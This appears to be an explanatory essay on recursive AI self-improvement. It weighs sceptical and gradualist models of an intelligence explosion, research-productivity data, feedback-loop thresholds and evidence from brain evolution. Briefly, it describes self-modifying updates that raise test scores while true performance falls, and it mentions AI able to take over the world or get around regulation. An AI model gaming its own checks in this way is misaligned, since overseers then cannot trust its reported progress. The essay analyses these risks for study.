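Research effort in the US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. These estimates could exaggerate the decline if the researchers missed some research spending in earlier decades, though they tried hard to avoid this. The researchers also suggest that the productivity of chip research may have fallen so fast partly because the field's rapid expansion used up ideas sooner.

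A comment in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether percentage growth is the right measure. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so another doubling added about 32 million times as many transistors as a doubling did in 1970. Measured by transistors added, each researcher was achieving far more than before. Bloom and his co-authors concede that their paper's title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

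Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that AI researchers would face this decline too. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. An AI may fish better than a person, but the remaining fish would still be harder to catch. He grants AI one advantage. Part of the decline occurs because people must learn more and more before they can contribute, and machines handle large bodies of knowledge well.

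### How strong the growth assumption is

Thorstad's larger complaint is that advocates of an intelligence explosion predict extraordinary growth on thin evidence. If intelligence grew at 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. By contrast, in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

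Growth of this kind can stop well before the curve predicts. A model of world population published in 1960 fit past data well and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth then slowed. Anyone who forecasts rapid growth in intelligence therefore has to explain why it would last through many rounds of improvement.

Thorstad finds no such explanation in Chalmers, who supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. Turing was only somewhat better than an average person at designing machines, but he designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Using Turing as the example also equates intelligence with skill at design, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable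 to do what he did.

In Bostrom's model, an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He assumed that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, so that intelligence would become infinite in finite time. He supported this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had kept computers doubling in power. But Bloom and colleagues' figures show that the effort rose 18-fold. This is Thorstad's most damaging point, though it only removes one argument for an intelligence explosion.

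He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

These comparisons depend on the scale used to measure performance. In chess and Go, performance is usually measured by Elo rating, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody knows which scale best measures the ability to do AI research, so results from games can't show how fast that ability grows.

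Thorstad's case is strong against a confident forecast that intelligence will grow a thousandfold in months. It is much weaker against forecasts of slower acceleration, and he accepts that more modest claims about AI and economic growth deserve serious consideration.

### Bottlenecks

The slowest steps in a process limit how fast the whole process can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI could do 80 days' worth of the work. Even if AI did that work instantly, the rest would still take 20 days, so the project would go only five times faster, however capable the AI became at its share.

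In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1/(1 − p + p/s). Some results are:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that work goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 times | 10 times |
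| 99 per cent | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Experiments are probably among the slow steps in AI research. A training run that needs a month on the available chips takes a month whether a person or an AI designed it. Some data also arrive slowly. To learn whether an AI gives good advice about a year-long project, developers may have to wait for the project to finish. More chips would shorten many experiments, but making chips requires mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

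The formula assumes researchers need the same amount of slow work as before. But they could use the extra thinking to choose better experiments or run smaller ones. If this halved the slow part in the example, the project would take 10 days and research would go ten times faster. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, with the same computers, might make progress 50 times faster. He thought giving the same researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. He offered no calculation for either figure.

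A fivefold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into two. But self-improvement continues only if each new AI speeds up research more than the last one did. Once the slow steps take up all the research time, a better AI helps only if it shortens those steps. How tightly compute limits AI research today is disputed.

### When the researchers multiply

Growth can continue despite falling research productivity if the number of researchers rises fast enough. The supply of human researchers depends on population, education and money. AI researchers are software, so better chips or more efficient programs would let a company run more of them. Those improvements would then supply some of the extra labour needed for the next ones.

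Chips show how this could work. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while the research needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold. On average, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose AI did all this research, and each doubling allowed twice as many AI researchers to work on the next. The workforce would double while the task grew by only 14 per cent, so each doubling would take about 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first took two years, the second would take about 14 months and the third about eight.

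No real chip industry could follow this schedule for long, because factories take years to build and transistors cannot shrink indefinitely. But the example shows that growth can accelerate despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity. The result is the opposite for the US economy, where research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year while efficiency grew by only a couple of per cent a year or less. A research workforce that grew only as fast as efficiency would fall further short of offsetting the lost productivity every year.

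The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* reports a version of this reply from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns to research if the returns diminish slowly enough. The dispute then depends on how quickly ideas for better AI run out, which we cannot learn from the history of chips or crops. Their argument also assumes that extra researchers can be put to use, so a shortage of experiments would weaken it.

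### Programs that run out of steam

An older objection comes from the history of AI. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes a widespread view among researchers that the idea of a machine that can improve itself without limit is a "bootstrap fallacy". Self-improvement was a proposed topic for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. For the next fifty years, programs that learned from experience could not get beyond the area their designers had chosen. More general programs "learned" only when people reprogrammed them. Lenat's AM and its successor, Eurisko, came closest to escaping this pattern, but they also stalled.

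Theory also gives a reason to expect limits. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions about which patterns are likely. Strong assumptions speed up learning but narrow what can be learned, while weak ones make learning too slow for large problems. Any useful learner therefore seems bound to be limited.

Hall asked whether there is a threshold above which self-improvement no longer runs into diminishing returns. Computing has a similar threshold. A machine with a small set of basic operations can compute anything any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Hall used "universality" for a comparable level of learning ability, at which a program could keep improving itself without limit.

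Hall concluded that such a level is possible, mainly because the scientific community seems to have reached it. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others try different ones, and science has replaced one theory after another with no sign of a final limit. He thought evolution might be a second example. Like AM, it searches for useful structures and builds on them, and one might have expected it to stall at single-celled life. Because it continued, he inferred that some unknown mechanism keeps its search manageable as organisms become more complex.

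Universality would not guarantee fast progress, however. Science could keep advancing forever while each advance took more work than the last, which is the pattern Bloom and his co-authors found. Hall himself expected a slow start, because he thought unlimited improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Language models have reversed that order, so one of his reasons for expecting delay no longer holds.

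*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most attempts at autonomous self-improvement still level off quickly. It returns to the idea of a threshold, proposing that language models have a threshold like the one the mathematician John von Neumann described for self-reproducing machines. He thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. The paper's hypothesis rests on an analogy, and stalled programs cannot show whether a more capable one would get past the threshold.

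### Limits from logic and information theory

Yampolskiy collects arguments that self-improvement has a ceiling or is impossible. Some are correct but matter little for the near future. The laws of physics limit how much any computer can calculate, but today's machines are far below those limits. Some tasks also have a best possible performance. Programs can already play checkers perfectly, so more intelligence would not improve their play.

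One supposed proof that self-improvement is impossible depends on counting a program as able to solve a problem if it can solve it eventually, by any route. By that definition, a program that can turn itself into one that solves the problem could already solve it, so it has not really improved. But a program that needs a year to redesign itself and can then solve such problems in a second has improved in every practical sense.

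Another argument uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Suppose a program writes a successor without any outside information, and each successor does the same. Anyone could recreate the nth version from the original program and the number n, so the nth version can contain only about log n more bits of information than the original, or about 20 bits after a million rounds. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved a result of this kind, and Yampolskiy concludes from it that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice.

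But a system can gain ability without gaining information in this sense. The rules of Go fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position. AlphaGo Zero became stronger by working out consequences of those rules, which required computation but no outside facts. Mahoney's result does limit what an isolated system can learn about questions its starting information does not settle, such as whether a new drug works.

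Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats chance on average over all possible problems. That average includes worlds in which the past does not help predict the future. In the actual world, patterns tend to continue, so a method that recognises more of them will do better. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next toss will be heads. Its predictions soon reflect a coin's bias, and it loses very little if the coin is fair. People can also recognise patterns that the rule misses, such as strict alternation, and the theorem does not prevent a machine from recognising more than people do.

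Moser and colleagues say that self-improvement can still occur despite their proof that no automatic gate is perfect. The proof does not apply to a gate that consults a person. In their chain of misleading updates, test scores rise while true performance falls, even though nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a program solves 100 tasks correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task and breaks another. After 50 updates it scores 50, but it can solve only 50 tasks instead of 100. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

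### Learning from one's own output

The most relevant result from information theory is the data-processing inequality. If Y depends on X, and someone calculates Z from Y alone, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. If X is the world, Y is a model's training data and Z is a successor trained only on the model's output, then the successor cannot contain more information about the world than the original data did.

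*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes a sceptical case based partly on what happens when a model trains on its own output. If the model learns to reproduce that output perfectly, it ends up where it began. If it drifts away, nothing in the process makes the change an improvement, and it may lose rare but important cases. To improve, the system needs something that can prove its current beliefs wrong, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement.

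A small share of outside information may be enough to correct errors. In a simple model from the paper, each new version blends the previous one with data from the world. If outside data make up one half of the first blend, one third of the second, one quarter of the third and so on, a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares fall faster, to one quarter, one ninth, one sixteenth and so on, about half of the original error never goes away.

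The inequality therefore rules out learning new facts about the world in a closed loop, but most proposals for self-improvement do not involve a closed loop. An AI that runs experiments receives new information, and one that proves theorems makes better use of the information it already has. Zenil and his co-authors accept both points. They argue that self-improvement needs models that build and test explicit structures such as programs and equations, and they count the recent frontier models Fable and Astra as steps in that direction. Their objection applies mainly to language models that learn only by predicting text.

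### Knowing what to work on

Outside checks can also be too narrow. Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on tasks that a computer can mark. He argues that this progress does not show that models are improving at the rest of what research requires. He also worries that many copies of one model will settle on the same ideas, and compares the result to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its speaker.

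He cites a study from the summer of 2026 as evidence. AI agents received the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded their attempts. The agents could do the engineering, but they chose poor hypotheses and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. This is good evidence about the models tested but weaker evidence about later ones, since developers may find ways to train models to choose better hypotheses and drop failed approaches, even though no computer can mark those choices as right or wrong.

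*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, also treats research taste, the ability to recognise which problems are worth pursuing, as a central part of the sceptical case. It adds that models get worse when they train on their own output without an outside signal, and that even with such a signal, a shortage of computing power may prevent explosive growth. But it points out that none of these results limits what AI can achieve when people choose the direction and AI makes each round of work more efficient. The survey says this arguably describes what the leading companies already do.

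## The case for gradual self-improvement through AI research

Many researchers expect AI to improve itself through the ordinary work of AI research. On this view, the research process that improves AI combines people, AI models and computers, and AI's share of the work grows gradually. Anthropic describes its own history this way. From 2021 to 2023 its staff wrote code and documents themselves. Over the next two years they used chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into text editors. In 2025 and 2026 coding agents began to write and edit whole files. It is hard to say when in this history self-improvement began.

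On the gradual view, the dispute over self-improvement is a question of measuring how much a better model speeds up work on the next one, and whether that speedup outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

### Mediocre self-improvement comes first

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He reasons that if a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because the earlier investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

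Christiano's test for gradual progress is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expects that it will. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Output was growing about 3 per cent a year when he wrote.

Christiano and Yudkowsky later debated AI research in particular. Christiano said that people can measure AI's ability to make further AI progress without human input, and he expects this ability to rise continuously. When AI takes over the research from people, he expects AI to improve at first on the same timescale as it did under human researchers just before.

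Yudkowsky's main reply is that small differences in design can produce very large differences in results. Debating the 2018 essay with Christiano, he points out that no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from transforming the economy until an AI arrives that can get around them, so he doubts that the four-year doubling will ever happen. This is a good objection to Christiano's test, but a weaker one to Christiano's claim about AI research, because an AI company can start using a better research tool on the day it is ready.

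### From all of AI progress to software alone

In 2023, Tom Davidson built a quantitative model of the gradual view in a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that capabilities in the model rise continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. The model also includes spending on chips, hardware research, and AI that automates part of the work before it can do all of it.

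Davidson forecast gradual but fast progress. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) that Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

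Davidson's later work focuses on software, which can improve performance on existing chips. This matters because sceptics often doubt that AI could design and build better chips quickly enough for an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider AI that can do all of AI research, from choosing questions to testing new systems. They conclude from evidence on past research that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips.

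Eth and Davidson also examine two obstacles. Training a model from scratch takes months, and many experiments use a lot of compute. They argue that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so these obstacles could shrink as research advances. This argument is weaker if researchers need larger experiments as models grow, and Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody has established whether this is true.

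In a talk published as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He thought full automation of AI research might make software progress ten times faster. If the gains from software and compute simply add together, then with compute no longer growing, software would have to advance twice as fast to maintain the old overall pace. A tenfold speed-up in software would therefore make overall progress five times faster.

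How long such a speed-up lasts depends on how much room for improvement remains. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore models in more detail the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and how much further software can then improve before reaching its limits.

### When progress accelerates by itself

Cunningham and colleagues provide the most developed form of the argument. Their basic model has three parts:

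1. Research improves algorithmic efficiency, A. The rate of improvement, dA/dt, also depends on how high A already is. Past discoveries can provide tools for new ones, but they can also use up the easy ideas.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine AI capability, C.
3. More capable AI helps with research, which raises dA/dt.

A therefore affects its own rate of improvement through two feedback loops, one direct and one through C. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 per cent rise in A raises C by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in C raises dA/dt by 0.35 per cent, the loop through C has a strength of 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, their combined strength is 1.2.

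Progress accelerates when this total exceeds one, even if the number of people and the amount of compute stay fixed. The percentage growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A, so it goes up if a one per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than one per cent. When the total is exactly one, growth is exponential. When it is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises. In most industries, including software, the direct loop alone is too weak, which is another way of saying that research productivity is falling.

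If the total is 1.2, the rate of improvement is proportional to A to the power 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. These intervals add up to 6/(1 − 0.87), so A becomes infinite after about 46 months.

With a power of 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The two cases look similar at first and then move far apart:

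| Total gain in efficiency | Power 0.8 | Power 1 | Power 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 40 months | 30 months | 23 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |
| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 605 months | 120 months | 43 months |

Real growth would hit limits long before month 46. After 40 doublings, the next one would have to take about 17 hours, much less time than a training run for a leading model. By then, developers would also need only about a trillionth of the original compute to reach a given capability, and no algorithm can reduce the computation to nothing. The elasticities would fall as research approached such limits, and once their total dropped below one, growth would slow. The equation reaches infinity because it assumes the elasticities stay constant.

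### Three quantities to measure

To connect the model to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort. They can then rewrite the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

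In the example, the direct loop contributes 0.5 of the required total of one, leaving a gap of 0.5. The loop through AI contributes 0.7, or 1.4 times the gap. The product of the three terms is this ratio, so it exceeds one exactly when the loops add up to more than one.

The return to research is the total gain in algorithmic efficiency from more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In the example, if one per cent more effort raises dA/dt by one per cent, the return is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. During steady growth, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. The estimate applies to automated research only if AI effort builds on existing ideas in the same way as human effort. If AI researchers mostly find easy improvements and then stall, an estimate based on human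 research will overstate their prospects.

*Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, a group that assesses risks from frontier AI, calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its model. This relationship describes how much research gains from a more capable AI.

This term can be estimated from spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, a one per cent increase in an input raises research effort by one per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. Suppose the company spends 10 per cent of its budget on running AI researchers, and a one per cent rise in their capability has the same effect as running 0.5 per cent more of them. Research effort then rises by 0.05 per cent. If AI researchers later account for 60 per cent of the budget, the same rise in capability increases research effort by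 0.3 per cent. The loop can therefore strengthen over several years as AI takes on more of the work, without a sudden change in any model.

Improvements in AI can also add less and less to research progress. If AI can run experiments but can't choose good ones, human judgement becomes the scarce input. A shortage of compute for experiments would have a similar effect. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute labour for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham et al. suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much progress they would make with twice as much of either.

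The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability is easier to estimate if we assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, because many studies have measured the effect of compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, so the assumption is not quite right. In an extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only while compute kept growing, and an AI with a fixed supply of chips would soon stop improving.

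This finding is a serious problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion from software alone, but it may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Because compute was growing quickly, they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of small training runs. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for them.

The threshold for algorithmic efficiency does not depend on the scale used for capability, so it avoids the problem of scale that affects Good's argument. Squaring a capability score would double the response of capability to efficiency and halve the response of research effort to capability, leaving their product unchanged. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put this product below one for now, though it appears to be rising.

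### How abrupt the threshold would be

Yudkowsky objects that a gradual increase in the strength of a feedback loop need not produce a gradual change in its results. In the 2021 debate, he answered Christiano's remark about mediocre self-improvement by returning to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 others but grows if it leads to 1.001. He thought AI that was mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that was great at it.

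The comparison leaves out how long each round takes. A factor of 1.001 per round makes a reaction only about 2.7 times as strong after a thousand rounds. Those rounds can take seconds or less in a nuclear pile, but they would take 500 years if each required a new AI model and six months of work. Crossing the threshold by a small margin would therefore be hard to notice. The change could still be abrupt if a single discovery raised the strength of the loop from well below one to well above it, or if the rounds became very short, for example because most of the gains came from changes to scaffolds, which need no training run.

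Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model of the threshold based on the reproduction number used in the study of epidemics, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. The model divides the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above one, a small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below one, the effect fades.

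In this model, a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much money or compute developers have. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

Burtsev also shows that fast progress and self-amplifying progress are different. A company that doubles its research budget may improve its models faster without changing the reproduction number, because it also uses up easy improvements faster. A loop can also pass the threshold while progress still looks ordinary. A steep rise in test scores therefore does not by itself show that AI progress has become self-sustaining.

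*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Progress can speed up without meeting this standard. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last, but a company can now apply four times as much machine labour to it, the improvement arrives in half the time. Sunehag's standard is useful for judging whether a system has become better at making improvements, but people affected by the technology may care more about how soon those improvements arrive.

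### Loops beyond one laboratory

If the improver is a research process, it can span several companies. Laboratories copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and use the same software. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together even when each falls short alone. Suppose that a gain at either of two similar laboratories produces a further gain 0.7 times as large at that laboratory and another 0.5 times as large at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but the further gains total 1.2 times the original, so successive gains grow. Hanson argued in 2008 that innovations spread, and in this example that spread makes progress accelerate.

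Money creates further loops. A company with a more capable model can earn more or attract more investment, then buy more chips and data for the next model. If capability raised income enough, progress could accelerate even without better algorithms. Cunningham and his co-authors think such loops already operate in individual firms, but they leave them out of their main calculation, partly because the larger economic ones would be slower. A company has to order chips and wait for data centres, but it can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it.

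A faster loop can also operate inside the laboratory. AI can find ways to run models with less compute, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. Combined with the loop from better training, this could exceed the threshold even if neither loop does alone.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of model training much more than others, so progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a training process that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, half for each algorithm. If AI makes the improvable algorithm ten times as efficient, the run needs 55 units, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold.

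The feedback loop weakens as the second algorithm improves. At the start, a one per cent improvement in that algorithm raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold improvement, another one per cent raises efficiency by only about 0.09 per cent. If a feedback loop ran through this algorithm and started with a strength of 0.7, its strength would therefore fall to about 0.13. Progress would slow unless AI also began to improve the first algorithm.

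A spurt can also end because one kind of improvement has a low limit. If the programs that carry out a model's basic calculations use 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, improving them can yield at most a twofold gain. Other kinds of algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may improve much further.

AI is likely to help most where it can check its results quickly and with little compute. It can test within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new architecture is better may take a large training run. The first spurts of progress should therefore come from tasks such as making models cheaper to run.

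Burtsev's model produces spurts for a more general reason. He assumes that every approach to AI has a limit, and that progress gets harder as research nears it. In one version, the difficulty is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 four fifths of the way there. If the boost from AI stays at 3, the reproduction number starts at 1.5 and falls to one when research is a third of the way to the limit. After that, gains no longer amplify each other. A new approach could move the limit and start another spurt.

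Researchers who agree that AI is speeding up research disagree about where this will lead. Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. METR's researchers list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

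### Narrow acceleration

AI could also get better at AI research much faster than at most other work. Cunningham and his co-authors represent this by separating the narrow capability AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability it needs for the rest of the economy. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into research, so broad capability has no effect on whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates.

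Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much it keeps gaining from better algorithms. Suppose the research loops have a total strength of 1.2, but each one per cent rise in efficiency reduces the response of broad capability by 0.3 per cent. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so its growth slows down even though algorithms improve faster and faster.

Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. They expect it would also affect other fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics, games and much of programming, while messier fields moved slowly. This could happen if the remaining obstacles to broad capability are mostly a lack of data. A program can check a formal proof or whether new code runs faster, but nobody can check business strategy or medical care as quickly.

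A narrow acceleration would make Christiano's test a poor warning sign. AI research could pass the threshold while world output kept growing at its usual rate, and the first clear evidence would appear inside AI companies. This would support part of Yudkowsky's objection, even if AI's ability to do research had improved as gradually as Christiano expects.

Narrow progress could also suddenly become broad. An AI trying to raise its benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating a model's weights while people use it. Such a model could learn ordinary jobs from limited experience, so the shortage of data would hold back broad capability much less.

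## What the record of brain evolution shows

The arguments from human evolution depend on claims about fossils, brains and animal learning, which biologists have investigated for reasons unrelated to AI. Some of their findings concern how abrupt the human rise was and how much of it came from larger brains, new wiring or culture. Others concern how quickly natural selection can add information to a genome and whether it can become better at finding improvements.

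### Brain size over seven million years

A fossil skull shows roughly how large the brain was, because the brain fills most of the space inside it. Biologists now use the word hominins for what Yudkowsky calls hominids. The brain sizes below come mainly from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

| Hominins | When they lived | Brain volume |
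|---|---|---|
| The earliest hominins | About 7 million years ago | About 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | About 3 million years ago | About 450 ml |
| *Homo erectus* | From about 2 million years ago | Roughly 600 to 1,200 ml |
| *Homo naledi* | At the same time as Neanderthals | 465 to 610 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | About 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | About 430 ml |
| Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | The last few hundred thousand years | About 1,350 to 1,500 ml |

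Not every lineage followed the upward trend. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain no larger than a great ape's. Average brain size in *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age and has fallen since, so farming, writing and science all developed without further growth.

Palaeontologists disagree about whether brains grew steadily or in bursts when new species appeared, with little change in between. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* by separating growth within species from differences between species, using brain volumes from 285 fossil individuals. Because the dates, body weights, species labels and family trees are all uncertain, they ran their models on 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values.

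One study found that brains grew over time within species, after allowing for body weight, and that new species did not bring separate jumps in size. Growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, an earlier comparison of whole species, also favoured a model in which growth accelerated.

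This does not settle the dispute. The team had no body weight estimates for 184 of the 285 individuals, so it assigned them weights from the range for each species. Most hominin species have left only a few skulls, which makes it hard to tell a slow rise from no change. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes repeated periods without growth, both in single regions and across the Old World, and argues that social competition within species would have produced a smoother rise.

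If Püschel and colleagues are right, the evidence slightly supports those who expect gradual progress. Soares's argument for an abrupt jump is about ability rather than brain size, and the later version based on thresholds starts from the premise that brains grew in small steps. The analysis also supports part of Yudkowsky's inference from hominid brains, since he assumed steady or slightly accelerating progress. The objection that selection on intelligence may have become stronger still stands. Püschel and colleagues think the pattern fits a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language, which would have strengthened selection over time.

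### More neurons or a new design

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compares brains by their number of neurons. She dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, so that a count from a small sample gives an estimate for the whole. Her results show that the relation between brain size and neuron number differs between groups of mammals. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the main advantage of primates is that they pack more neurons into the same volume.

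The human brain fits the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, which builds on Herculano-Houzel's counts, reports that it has the mass expected for a primate with that many neurons. The volumes of grey and white matter in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are also as expected, as is the share of the brain's neurons found there. The paper concludes that the human brain is remarkable among primates only for its total number of neurons, about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan.

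The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion would be about twice as many as the other great apes have, if the ape counts are right.

A large total number of neurons is also not enough for human intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion by Herculano-Houzel's count. Any explanation of human intelligence based on neuron numbers therefore has to consider where the neurons are.

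There is genetic evidence for both growth and redesign. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of one short stretch of DNA were a major cause of brain growth in monkeys, apes and humans. If so, selection could have enlarged the brain by repeating a change that had already worked, which fits the view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Other genes affect wiring. Humans have SRGAP2C, a duplicated gene that other living apes lack. When researchers add it to mice, connections between neurons mature more slowly and become denser. Counting neurons can't reveal a change like this, because two brains with the same number of neurons can have different connections.

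The neuron counts give advocates of seed AI some support, because they suggest that a fairly simple change had a very large effect. They are also evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that better algorithms account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, since they suggest that much of it came from more hardware. An AI with a fixed supply of chips cannot triple its hardware, so on this reading the human case is weaker evidence of how far such an AI could get by improving its software.

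### Children, apes and puzzle boxes

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared the abilities of individual children and apes by giving the same 16 tasks to children aged two and a half, chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and orangutans. *The lemur baseline* explains that ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden object, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The other six were social, such as learning from a demonstration, understanding a gesture and working out what someone intended.

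The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both ape species on the social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann's team took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. On that interpretation, a young child's main advantage is in learning from other people.

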